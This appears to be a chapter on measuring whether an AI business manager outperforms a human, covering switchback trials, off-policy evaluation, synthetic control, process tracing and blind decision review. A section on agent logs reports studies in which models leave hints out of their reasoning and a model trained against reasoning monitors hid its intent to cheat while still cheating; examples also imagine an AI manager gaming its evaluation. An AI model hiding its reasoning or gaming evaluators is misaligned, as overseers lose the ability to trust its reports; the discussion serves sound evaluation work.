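GPT-5.5 defended the Stockholm café's opening hours by saying that there were no sales outside them, but, as Petersson pointed out, the café had never been open at any other time. The lack of sales at seven in the morning, for example, couldn't show whether people would have bought anything then.

Records can't show the value of an untried option unless the evaluator assumes that it resembles one that has been tried. A café that has always opened from nine to five can learn about opening at seven by trying it for a few mornings, but not by collecting ten more years of the same sales records. The owner should pick those mornings at random, because a manager who opens early only when trade looks promising will make early opening look better than it is. Decision markets, which reward people for predicting the results of different options, need some random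 choice for the same reason. A single organisation can run this kind of experiment on its own, without a trial across many firms.

### Taking turns

In a *switchback* experiment, control of one organisation switches between two options in random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies of dairy cows around 1940. Milk yield varies so much between cows that researchers got more precise results by changing each cow's diet than by comparing cows on different diets.

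Technology companies often use switchbacks for another reason. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing algorithm. If half the drivers in a city used it, their behaviour would affect what the other half earned, so the company switches the whole city between the old and new algorithms.

A café owner could test an AI manager in the same way, by putting it in charge for three of the next six weeks, chosen at random, and a human in charge for the other three.

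| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Human | AI | AI | Human | AI | Human |
| Profit | $900 | $1,150 | $1,200 | $1,050 | $1,300 | $1,100 |

The AI's weeks average $1,217 and the human's $1,017, a gap of $200. Trade was generally picking up over the six weeks, so if each manager had served three weeks in a row, whoever went second would have looked better. When the order is random, the trend is equally likely to help either of them.

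Six weeks are still too few. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six. In a permutation test like the one on the real-money contest, only two of them give a gap of $200 or more in either direction: the real order and the one that swaps the two sets of weeks. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The AI already has the three best weeks, so no result from this experiment could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With four weeks each, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

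Strict alternation would be simpler than a random order, but it could coincide with another cycle, such as a nearby office that pays its staff every second Friday. The managers would also know when their turns end. The analysis by Bojinov and colleagues assumes that results do not depend on future assignments, which is reasonable for taxi passengers, who don't know the next hour's fare. But a manager who knows that the other one takes over on Monday can let the stock run down over the weekend and show a higher profit. The owner should therefore draw each week's manager as late as possible.

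AHL Partners, a London hedge fund, has run an experiment comparing human traders with an algorithm. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analyses 2,271 of its orders from 2016, in ten markets for share-index futures. For each order, the firm randomly chose whether a person or the algorithm would carry it out, then measured slippage, roughly how much worse the price was than the market's midpoint. One method was cheaper by 1.11 hundredths of a percent (p = 0.010), or about $2,200 on an order of $20 million. The difference was clear in only two of the ten markets when each was analysed separately, so the firm needed the pooled data to be confident of it.

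To protect its secrets, AHL did not disclose which method was the human one. It also randomised only orders within a set size range, so the experiment can't show which method is better for the largest orders, where a mistake would cost most.

### What one manager leaves to the next

*Carryover* is the effect of an earlier assignment on later results. Bojinov and Shephard found little sign that the method used for one order affected the cost of later ones. Carryover would be much greater between two managers taking turns running a café, because each inherits the other's stock, staff and reputation.

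Suppose the human would earn $1,000 a week if left in charge and the AI would earn $1,200, because it keeps the shelves better stocked. In the first week after a handover, the new manager inherits the old one's stock, so either of them earns $1,100. If control changes every week, every week is a first week, so both managers average $1,100 and the measured difference between them is zero. If control changes every four weeks, the AI averages $1,175 and the human $1,025, so the measured difference is $150 instead of the true $200.

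Longer blocks reduce this bias but leave fewer comparisons. A 24-week period has only six four-week blocks, which, like the six weeks in the table, can never produce a p-value below 0.10. The owner can also discard the first week of each block, called a *burn-in* period. In the example, this recovers the full $200 but loses a quarter of the data.

Carryover can also make the worse manager look better. Suppose the AI gains $100 a week by giving the staff exhausting shifts, but their low morale costs the café $150 the following week, whoever is in charge. If the owner tosses a coin every week to choose the manager, the $150 falls equally often on the AI's weeks and the human's, so it cancels out of the comparison. The AI appears to be $100 a week better, but leaving it in charge permanently would make the café $50 a week worse off than leaving the human in charge.

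Bojinov and colleagues worked out how often to switch between two options when the effects of each carry over for a known time. Switching too often leaves few periods long enough to show an option's full effect, while switching too rarely leaves too few independent comparisons. In their best design, the company tosses a fair coin to choose the option about once per carryover length, so every two hours if effects last two hours, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long.

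If the evaluator doesn't know how long carryover lasts, it is safer to overestimate it. In one simulation, the true effect was 3 and carryover lasted two periods. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of about 2. Assuming three periods gave the right average, though the variance of the estimate was 50% higher.

Bojinov and colleagues recommend running an experiment for more than 100 times the length of the carryover if that length has to be estimated from the data. A ride-hailing company can do this because the effect of a temporary price rise typically fades within an hour or two, and 200 hours is just over a week. A café that takes two weeks to use up its old stock would need nearly four years.

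Carryover often fades gradually instead of ending on a particular day. Hu and Wager showed that in this case the error of an ordinary switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times as long without carryover. Burn-in periods recover most of the difference. But their analysis excludes effects that persist or accumulate, such as the loss of a barista who resigns because of the AI and doesn't return when the human takes over. The estimate also applies only to the conditions during the test, so a switchback run in December doesn't measure how the AI manages a café at other times of year.

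### Learning from another manager's records

If a manager's past choices included some randomness, an evaluator can use the records to estimate how a different manager would have done. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, where a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to past results that followed actions the new policy would take more often:

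weight = new policy's probability of the action taken / old policy's probability of that action

estimated value of the new policy = average of (weight × result)

Suppose the café opened at seven on 20 randomly chosen days out of 100 and at nine on the other 80. It made $500 a day when it opened early and $400 when it opened late. An AI proposes opening early on 60% of days. Each early day gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each late day a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate is

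(20 × 3 × $500 + 80 × 0.5 × $400) / 100 = $460 a day

compared with the $420 a day that the café actually made. Nobody had to put the AI in charge to find this out.

The formula also shows the flaw in GPT-5.5's argument about the opening hours. If the café never opens at seven, the old probability of opening then is zero, and the records contain no early days to weight.

Human managers rarely record the probabilities behind their choices. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that an evaluator who has to estimate them may get a biased answer. The bias can be severe if the manager knew something that isn't in the records, such as the date of a street festival. An AI manager's probabilities are easier to estimate, because an evaluator can give the same model the same information a hundred times and count how often it opens early. That works for a choice between two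 opening times, but not for a negotiation by email, where the model may never write the same message twice.

A larger problem is that most management consists of many decisions that build on each other. To evaluate a whole sequence, the evaluator multiplies the weights of all its decisions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the sequence's weight is 2²⁰, or about one million.

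If the old manager chose between two options by coin toss 20 times in a row, and the new one would always choose the first, a past sequence counts towards the estimate of the new manager's results only if all 20 tosses picked the first option. That happens about once in a million sequences. With 1,000 past sequences, there is almost certainly no match, and the estimate is zero. If there is a single match, the estimate is over 1,000 times the result of that one sequence. The method is right on average, but almost every estimate it produces is badly wrong.

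*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data importance sampling needs can double with each additional decision. The same is true of a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights, which makes estimates steadier but introduces some bias. Researchers call this problem the "curse of horizon", and *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) observes that it makes the method worst where long-term planning matters. A run of Vending-Bench takes about 2,000 turns, according to Petersson's talk. If a new agent were just 1% more likely than the old one to take each action in that run, the run would get a weight of over 400 million.

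*Doubly robust* estimators reduce the problem by adding a model that predicts the results. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended them to sequences of decisions. For a single decision, the estimate is

predicted value of the new policy + average of (weight × (actual result − predicted result))

If the model predicts $480 for early days and $400 for late ones, the AI's proposal has a predicted value of 0.6 × $480 + 0.4 × $400 = $448. The early days averaged $20 more than predicted, which adds 20 × 3 × $20 / 100 = $12, and the total is again $460. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so large weights distort the estimate less when its predictions are good. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct, hence the name. But for an option nobody has tried, there are no results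 to correct the predictions, so the estimate depends entirely on the model.

### Running an AI in the shadow

A cautious company can try *shadow running*, in which a human stays in charge while an AI receives the same information and records what it would have done. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson advises every major company to build a shadow copy of itself to find out how close the company is to being replaceable.

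The shadow AI's record shows where its decisions differ from the human's. If the two would place the same order on 170 days out of 200, an evaluator only needs to examine the other 30. But the evaluator usually can't tell from the record who was right on those days, because the company only sees the result of the human's order.

The café can occasionally tell how the AI's order would have turned out. If the human orders 50 litres of milk and the café uses 45, it would have run out with the AI's order of 40. But if the human orders 40 and the café sells out, nobody knows whether the AI's 50 litres would have sold or gone sour, because the human's decision limits what demand the café can observe, as with the opening hours.

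The comparison also becomes less realistic as disagreements accumulate. An AI that would have dropped a supplier in March still has to respond to that supplier's late deliveries in April. It never faces the consequences of its own decisions, so shadow running can't show whether it would recover from a mistake or make it worse. It may also take more risks if its inputs show that nobody will act on its answers.

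A company can learn more from running an AI in shadow mode if it tosses a coin to choose which decision to follow whenever the AI and the current decision-maker disagree. In the café example, this would randomise the orders on 30 of the 200 days and leave the other 170 unchanged. Because the company knows the probability of each choice, it can also use the records later for off-policy evaluation. A person should still be able to veto dangerous proposals, but the company then won't learn how those proposals would have turned out.

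### Which decisions a firm can vary

An AI manager makes many decisions that a firm could vary cheaply. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop controlled prices, opening hours, stock and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who would work at the till. Decisions about prices, hours and advertising recur often, usually affect sales within days and are easy to reverse. Testing them still means using the worse option part of the time, and regular customers may resent a price that changes at random.

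Supplier contracts and hiring are harder to vary. The shop could divide its orders randomly between two suppliers, but it can't hire and dismiss the same person on alternate weeks. A merger or a round of layoffs happens once, takes years to show its full effect and changes the company itself. A government can't choose at random when to go to war, and trying to do so would be deeply immoral.

An organisation may still be able to experiment with parts of a large decision. After a merger, a retailer could test different ways of pricing the combined range of products, though this would not show whether it should have bought the other firm. An AI's success with prices also does not establish that it has good judgement about mergers, because pricing gives a manager frequent feedback and many chances to correct mistakes, while a merger gives almost none.

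## Estimating what would have happened in a single organisation

Most companies that put an AI in charge do it once, on a date they choose, without randomising anything. In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and have its AI double the revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would sign the legal documents, set up the bank account and file the taxes. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that Skyfall wanted a very small firm selling software subscriptions to other businesses.

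By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses. It reported that its system, Steve, had run two of them for over two months and the third for a week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the first business's monthly revenue had grown 127.7%, already past the July target, and that the second's was 3% below its level at purchase. The AI also had a smaller role than in the July plan. A human owner now makes the business-critical decisions, so the results are the joint work of the owner and the AI.

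### Before and after

Crediting Steve with all of the 127.7% revenue growth assumes that revenue would not have grown under anyone else. Skyfall measured the growth "over the last quarter", but Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. A new owner also brings money to spend, and revenue doesn't show what the growth cost.

Skyfall also chose which businesses to buy, presumably ones it thought could grow, and it has several chances to succeed. If one in ten such businesses would have doubled its revenue anyway, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two would do so. Skyfall plans to buy five more start-ups, which would bring its total to eight and raise the chance to 57%.

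A before-and-after figure can also understate the AI's performance. Revenue at the second business had been falling for five years, according to Skyfall, and has now stabilised. Ending 3% below the purchase level could be an improvement on what would have happened otherwise.

An *interrupted time series* allows for this by extending the old trend past the takeover:

revenue in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (months since takeover) + error

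Here a + b × t is the old trend, "after" is 0 before the takeover and 1 from then on, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. In an invented example, a software firm's monthly revenue is falling by $200 every month and is down to $10,000 when an AI takes over. Six months later, it is $9,700. The simple comparison shows a loss of $300, but the old trend would have brought revenue down to $8,800, so the AI's estimated effect is a gain of $900.

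The estimated gain depends on the shape of the trend. If the firm had been losing a constant percentage of its revenue, the forecast would be $8,929 and the gain $771. Over five years, the shape can affect the estimate much more, because the customers most likely to leave go first, so a long decline often flattens by itself. Skyfall's second business could have stabilised for that reason.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes this kind of analysis as effective for large short-term effects. Over longer periods, other events interfere. If a rival closes in the third month, the formula counts the customers gained from that rival as an effect of the AI. Gradual or delayed effects are also hard to detect, so the analysis may miss the results of an AI that spends half a year rebuilding a product.

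### Using other firms' histories

Other firms in the same market can show how much of a change came from the market. The simplest way to use them is *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change at the AI's firm) − (average change at the comparison firms)

The table continues the example with three comparison firms. The last column is for a second method, explained below.

| Firm | Six months before | At takeover | Six months after | Weight |
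|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's firm | $11,200 | $10,000 | $9,700 | – |
| A | $12,000 | $9,600 | $8,500 | 0.6 |
| B | $10,000 | $10,600 | $10,900 | 0.4 |
| C | $7,000 | $9,000 | $11,300 | 0 |
| Weighted average of A, B and C | $11,200 | $10,000 | $9,460 | – |

After the takeover, the three comparison firms gained $500 on average while the AI's firm lost $300. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore that the AI cost its firm $800. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the AI the firm would have changed by as much as the comparison firms did. That is hard to believe, because in the six months before the takeover the firm lost $1,200 while the comparison firms gained $67 on average.

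*Synthetic control*, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003 to study the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, replaces the plain average with a weighted one that resembles the firm's own past. If firm 1 has the AI and firms 2 to J + 1 do not, the estimate of firm 1's missing outcome in period t is

Ŷ₁ₜ = w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w₍J₊₁₎Y₍J₊₁₎ₜ

and the estimated effect is Y₁ₜ − Ŷ₁ₜ. The weights w cannot be negative and must add up to one. Among all the weights that satisfy these conditions, the method picks those that minimise

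√ Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ₁ − w₂Xₕ₂ − … − w₍J₊₁₎Xₕ₍J₊₁₎)²

Each X is a characteristic from before the takeover, such as past revenue or the number of subscribers, and v is the importance the analyst gives it. In the table, 60% of firm A plus 40% of firm B matches both earlier figures exactly. The same mixture makes $9,460 six months after the takeover, so the AI's estimated effect is a gain of $240. Four methods applied to the same firm have now given −$300, +$900, −$800 and +$240.

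Abadie's main example is the effect of reunification on West Germany's economy. No single country closely resembled West Germany, but a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands did. The mixture's average income per person in the 1980s was $15,802, compared with $15,809 for West Germany and $13,669 for a plain average of the 16 comparison countries. The other 11 countries got no weight. It is typical for only a few countries to get any weight, and this makes the estimate easy to criticise, because a reader who knows that Austria had an unusual decade can see how much that affects the result.

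A close match can also be an accident. With two past figures and three firms to mix, as in the table, a perfect fit means very little. Abadie warns that the danger is greatest when the record before the change is short, results are erratic and there are many candidate firms. A start-up with eight months of accounts is therefore a poor subject for the method, however many other start-ups the analyst can find. The analyst can test a match by pretending that the takeover happened earlier and seeing whether the mixture keeps tracking the firm up to the real date. The weights depend only on data from before the takeover, so Skyfall could publish them on the day it buys each of its next five businesses, before anyone can choose the weights that make Steve look best.

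As in a randomised trial, the AI looks better than it is if it takes customers from the comparison firms. If it won $200 of its monthly revenue from firm A, the mixture would otherwise have made $9,580, and the true gain is $120 instead of $240. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) develops a correction for comparison units that the change has affected, but analysts more commonly leave such units out. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for judging such studies, includes checks on whether the analyst excluded units exposed to similar policies or to shocks of their own, and whether the result holds when the units with the largest weights are dropped. In a study of an AI manager, other firms' use of AI counts as a similar policy. If firm B has handed its marketing to another model, the estimate no longer measures the difference between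 using an AI and not using one.

### A placebo test with twenty firms

A gap of $240 means little if firms often drift that far from their mixtures for no particular reason. The usual way to find out is a *placebo test*, which gives every comparison firm an imaginary AI:

1. Build a synthetic control for the AI's firm and measure how far the two differ before and after the takeover.
2. Do the same for each comparison firm, as if an AI had taken it over on the same date.
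3. For every firm j, calculate r, the typical gap after that date divided by the typical gap before it. (The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap.)
4. Count the firms, including the AI's, whose r is at least as large as that of the AI's firm, and divide by the total number of firms. The result is the p-value.

Dividing by the earlier gap keeps firms that never matched their mixtures from dominating the ranking. If the AI's firm missed its mixture by $50 before the takeover and $300 afterwards, its r is 6. With 19 comparison firms and no other r as high as 6, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If one comparison firm has an r of 7, the p-value is 0.10. With 19 comparison firms, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, the usual threshold, and with fewer than 19 no result could reach it.

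*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) proposes a version of the placebo test that leaves out two units at a time. This produces many more comparisons, so the possible p-values are much closer together. On data from a well-known study of a Californian tobacco tax, which covers 39 states, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026, and the refined test gives 0.024. The refinement helps most when there are too few units for the ordinary test to work.

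Both versions assume that every unit was equally likely to receive the treatment. Lei and Sudijono calculated that the tobacco result would stay significant as long as each state's chance was no more than about 1.4 times higher or lower than an equal share. When a company buys the most promising of 20 businesses, the chances could easily differ by more than that. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* presents its placebo analysis as a diagnostic, not a formal test, which seems the right way to treat a placebo analysis of a firm that wasn't chosen at random.

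### NetDragon's AI chief executive

In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese maker of online games listed in Hong Kong, named an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot" called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. ThePrint's *Can AI make good CEOs?* reported that the group's shares had risen over 18% by February 2023, while the Hang Seng Index of large Hong Kong companies had fallen 2.8%. Business Insider made the same comparison but reported a rise of 10% over six months.

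This is difference-in-differences with the index as the only comparison. ThePrint's figures imply an effect of about 21 percentage points, provided that NetDragon's shares would otherwise have followed an index of banks, insurers and much larger technology companies. It would be better to weight other Chinese games and education firms to match NetDragon's earlier share price, then run the placebo test on them. Even then, a gap of 21 points might not stand out, since a single mid-sized company's shares often drift that far from the market in half a year. A longer comparison would include the effects of other news. The investment newsletter emergingmarketskeptic reports in *NetDragon Websoft (HKG* that NetDragon announced plans in 2023 to spin off its overseas education business into a company listed in New York.

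The more basic question is what Tang Yu decided. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* (Cheng, 2022) reports that the AI team that included Tang Yu had dealt with more than 300,000 pending matters, sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, completed about 1,300 rewards and demerits for staff, and handled 90% of leave reviews. But the head of the programme told Cheng that Tang Yu still needed a long period of data collection before it could learn and make decisions independently. The company gave almost the same totals for approvals and reminders (NetDragon, 2024), and added project tracking, performance evaluations and training to the list of tasks.

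People kept the decisions that investors care about. PYMNTS describes Tang Yu as a decision-support tool and says that human executives kept the major decisions. NetDragon's *Management Team* doesn't mention Tang Yu. It lists Liu Luyuan as the group's chief executive since 2007 and Zheng Yicheng as chief executive director of the same Fujian subsidiary.

So the share price was a poor measure, whatever it was compared with. Automating leave requests might save staff time, which NetDragon could check by comparing approval times before and after. But the automation is very unlikely to have raised the value of a company worth about a billion dollars by a fifth. Publicity may have lifted the share price for a while, as it lifted early trade at the Stockholm café, but that would not be evidence of good management.

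### Tracing causes inside the case

The argument about NetDragon relied on details of the case instead of a comparison with other firms. Political scientists and historians call this *process tracing*. The researcher works out what should have happened along the way if each explanation were true, then looks for evidence of it in documents, dates and interviews. In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera made the names of two of these tests standard.

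A *hoop test* looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were true. If Tang Yu's management raised the share price, Tang Yu must have made some decisions that mattered to investors. The explanation fails this test and can be set aside. Passing would have proved little, because many executives make important decisions without moving the share price.

A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only slightly, because a true cause doesn't always produce such clear evidence.

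Bayes' rule expresses both in numbers. If H is the explanation and E the evidence,

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose an evaluator is investigating a business like Skyfall's first one. Hypothesis H is that emails written by the AI caused most of the growth in revenue, and the evaluator initially gives it a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI put a unique discount code in each email to lapsed customers. The evaluator judges that customers with these codes would have a 40% chance of accounting for most of the new revenue if H is true, but only a 5% chance if H is false. The records show that they do account for most of it. This multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.05 = 8, from 1/3 to 8/3, which is a probability of 73%.

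For a hoop test, the evaluator could check whether the growth began only after the AI started sending emails. The table uses an assumed 95% chance of passing this test if H is true and 50% if H is false.

| Test | Probability of H if the evidence is there | Probability of H if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: growth began after the emails | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun: revenue came through the codes | 73% | 17% |

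Skyfall's monthly figures would allow the same hoop test, since its first business either was or was not already growing when Steve took over.

The weak point is the probability of the evidence if H is false. Customers who were going to come back anyway would also use a discount code if they had one. An evaluator who thinks this likely might put the probability at 20% instead of 5%, and the same records would then raise the probability of H to only 40%. The evaluator also cannot treat every further clue as independent evidence. If an employee who has read the report on the discount codes says that the emails worked, that opinion adds almost nothing.

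Process tracing is best for finding out whether something contributed to an outcome. It seldom shows how large the contribution was, which an owner choosing between an AI and a $70,000 manager needs to know.

John Mayne, who developed *contribution analysis* while working for Canada's Auditor General, accepted this limit. In *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001), he asked evaluators of public programmes to build a case that a programme contributed to a result, without claiming to know exactly how much. The evaluator first writes down a *theory of change* (the steps by which the programme should lead to the result), its assumptions, and other influences that could produce the same result. The evaluator then gathers evidence on each step, assembles a "contribution story", and revises the story after collecting more evidence on its weakest parts.

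Skyfall has described few things in detail, but one is that Steve tested different emails to customers and adopted the versions that did best. A theory of change for the second business might be that better emails persuaded more trial users to pay, that fewer existing customers left, and that revenue therefore stopped falling. Email records can test the first step and cancellation records the second. The last is harder to test, because a lower price, a burst of advertising or a decline that was already ending could also have stabilised revenue. If cancellations had been falling for a year before Skyfall arrived, the theory would need revising.

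### Finding the expected story

The main objection to both methods is that evaluators tend to find what they expect. A person with a theory can explain almost any record. An evaluator who believes the AI's emails increased revenue can credit them if revenue rises, and if it falls, can blame the market and claim that revenue would have fallen further without them. The evaluator also chooses which documents to read and when to stop.

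*Addressing Attribution of Cause and Effect in Small n Impact Evaluations* (Howard White and Daniel Phillips, 2012) reviews methods for evaluating programmes with too few cases for statistical comparison. It distinguishes approaches that set out to test causal claims, including process tracing and contribution analysis, from those that rely mainly on what participants believe made the difference. Participants may credit a programme out of politeness, or credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. Evaluators have biases too, such as wanting to be hired again. Skyfall has an even more obvious interest in the outcome, because it develops Steve and also reports Steve's results.

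Several safeguards help, though none of them removes the problem:

- The evaluator writes down the theory, the rival explanations and the probabilities before seeing the results. In the email example, this would stop anyone from lowering 20% to 5% after finding the discount codes.
- Someone who doubts the theory looks for evidence for the rivals, with the same access and the same time.
- The evaluator reports evidence that should have been there and wasn't, as well as the evidence that was.
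- Two people judge the evidence separately, if possible without knowing whether the business did well, and publish where they disagree.

Skyfall has promised public dashboards showing each business's goals, metrics, decisions and changes to the system. Steve's proposals can include a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level, which records some expectations in advance. But the businesses will appear under anonymous names, without identifying details. Although this protects them, it makes it much harder for outsiders to choose similar firms for comparison, check the accounts or ask customers why they subscribed.

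### What an agent's log can prove

Anyone tracing the influence of a human chief executive has to rely on minutes, emails and memories, and many important conversations leave no record. But if an AI agent's harness saves everything, the log contains a complete, timestamped record of the messages the agent read, the prices it changed and the tools it used.

An evaluator can use the log to check whether the agent cut a price before or after sales rose, and whether it had information about a rival's closure at the time. The log can also separate the agent's decisions from the owner's. Before Steve acts, a set of rules determines whether the action runs automatically, runs with a notice to the owner, waits for approval or is blocked, and the rule that applied is recorded with the decision. An evaluator could count how many of the changes behind the 127.7% a person had proposed or approved. With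 a similar log for Tang Yu, an evaluator could have found out within an afternoon whether the AI decided anything beyond paperwork.

Even a complete log doesn't show what customers would have done otherwise. More detail can strengthen the main objection, because a log with a million entries can support many convincing stories.

The log may also contain the agent's stated reasons, because current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit what caused the action. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned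 it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Later that year, the evaluation group METR reported a more favourable result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed that they had used them. A model can accept a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it can't easily do a long calculation that way. This suggests that a business agent's log will probably show an elaborate plan, such as a scheme to fix prices with three rivals, but may not show a simple bias towards the first supplier on a list.

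Training can make the reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. All these experiments used models now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. But an evaluator can't assume that newer models report their reasons any better.

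In some transcripts from Andon Labs' 2026 simulations, the model's actions match its stated reasons. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, withheld a refund, reasoning that every dollar counted. Such cases can't show how often models act on reasons they leave out, because a reader sees only the reasons in the transcript. Explanations given afterwards, like GPT-5.5's defence of the café's opening hours, are even weaker evidence of why a model acted, since it may be justifying a choice it made for other reasons, or one that an earlier model made.

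With an AI, unlike a human executive, the evaluator can test a stated reason by repeating the decision. Suppose an agent cut its price and wrote that it did so because a rival had. The evaluator gives the same model the same log 100 times, then another 100 times with the rival's price removed. If the model cuts the price in 90 of the first set and 20 of the second, the rival's price was a cause of the decision, but if it does so in 90 and 88, the rival's price had almost no effect. The evaluator needs the exact version of the model and the full log, and has to remove every mention of the rival's price, including in the agent's own notes. The test explains why the agent cut the price, but to find out whether the cut made money, the evaluator still has to estimate what customers would have done at the old price.

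## Rating decisions by what was known when they were made

An evaluator who can't find out whether a price cut made money can still judge whether it was sensible, given what the agent knew. Similarly, an evaluator can tell that 120 eggs were a bad order for the Stockholm café, whose kitchen had no stove, without knowing how the café would have done under another manager.

Judging a decision separately from its result is a basic principle of *decision analysis*, a field the engineer Ronald Howard helped create in the 1960s. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* quotes him as saying that you can't "rate the quality of the decision from the quality of the outcome". He regarded a probability as a description of what a particular person knows, according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). A choice can therefore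 be right for someone with that knowledge and still turn out badly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains that poker players call it "resulting" when someone condemns a good play because it lost one hand.

Suppose one manager takes only gambles with a 60% chance of gaining $500 and a 40% chance of losing $500, which earn $100 on average. Another takes gambles with the odds reversed, which lose $100 on average. An evaluator who doesn't know which manager is which, and sees one gamble succeed, can be only 60% sure that the good manager took it. Even after three successes in a row, there is a 23% chance that the bad manager took the gambles. But an evaluator who can work out a gamble's odds can tell which manager took it before the outcome is known. This helps greatly in judging a strategist who makes only three large decisions in ten years.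 However, the evaluator has to estimate the odds of a business decision, and can't calculate them from the cards as in poker.

### What knowing the result does to a reviewer

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured how much results influence people who are trying to judge only the decision. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read the case twice, with other cases in between. They rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

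Across seven such pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

The effect of outcomes on ratings is larger when people see only one result, as reviewers normally do. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read one version. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, where some students remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Among people who said that results should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

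Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments replaced surgery with simple bets, so that nobody could suspect a hidden medical fact. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to bet 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Evaluators of AI managers would love to know what would have happened under a different decision, but knowing this would bias their ratings just as knowing the real result does.

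Results can still be fair evidence of a decision's quality. Baron and Hershey point out that the decision-maker may have known something the reviewer doesn't. A manager who orders 200 extra sandwiches and sells them all may have heard about a street festival. An AI agent's log removes much of this uncertainty, though it doesn't show what the model learned in training. Results also matter more when decision-makers have reason to mislead evaluators about what they knew. A reviewer can therefore rate the decision first, then look at the result and ask only whether it points to information missing from the file.

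### How to run a blind review

1. The evaluator picks a moment just before the decision and collects everything the decision-maker had seen by then, plus anything it could easily have looked up. Failing to check whether the kitchen has a stove is part of the mistake.
2. The evaluator removes the result and any hints of it. Reviewers who receive only failures will guess that every decision went wrong, so the sample should also include successes, ideally drawn at random.
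3. The evaluator hides who made the decision, and puts human and AI decisions in the same format.
4. Each reviewer writes down what they would have done before they read what the decision-maker chose.
5. The reviewers rate the choice separately, without discussing it. The National Academies' guide suggests four criteria: the decision should fit the facts, serve the organisation's values, be practical and leave room to adapt.
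6. The evaluator measures how much the reviewers agree.

One measure of agreement is r, the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from differences between the decisions, as opposed to differences between reviewers. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found an r of 0.25 among investors who judged business plans, so one investor's score depended mostly on who the investor was. Averaging n reviewers helps:

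reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an r of 0.25, the average of four reviewers has a reliability of 0.57, and it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.80.

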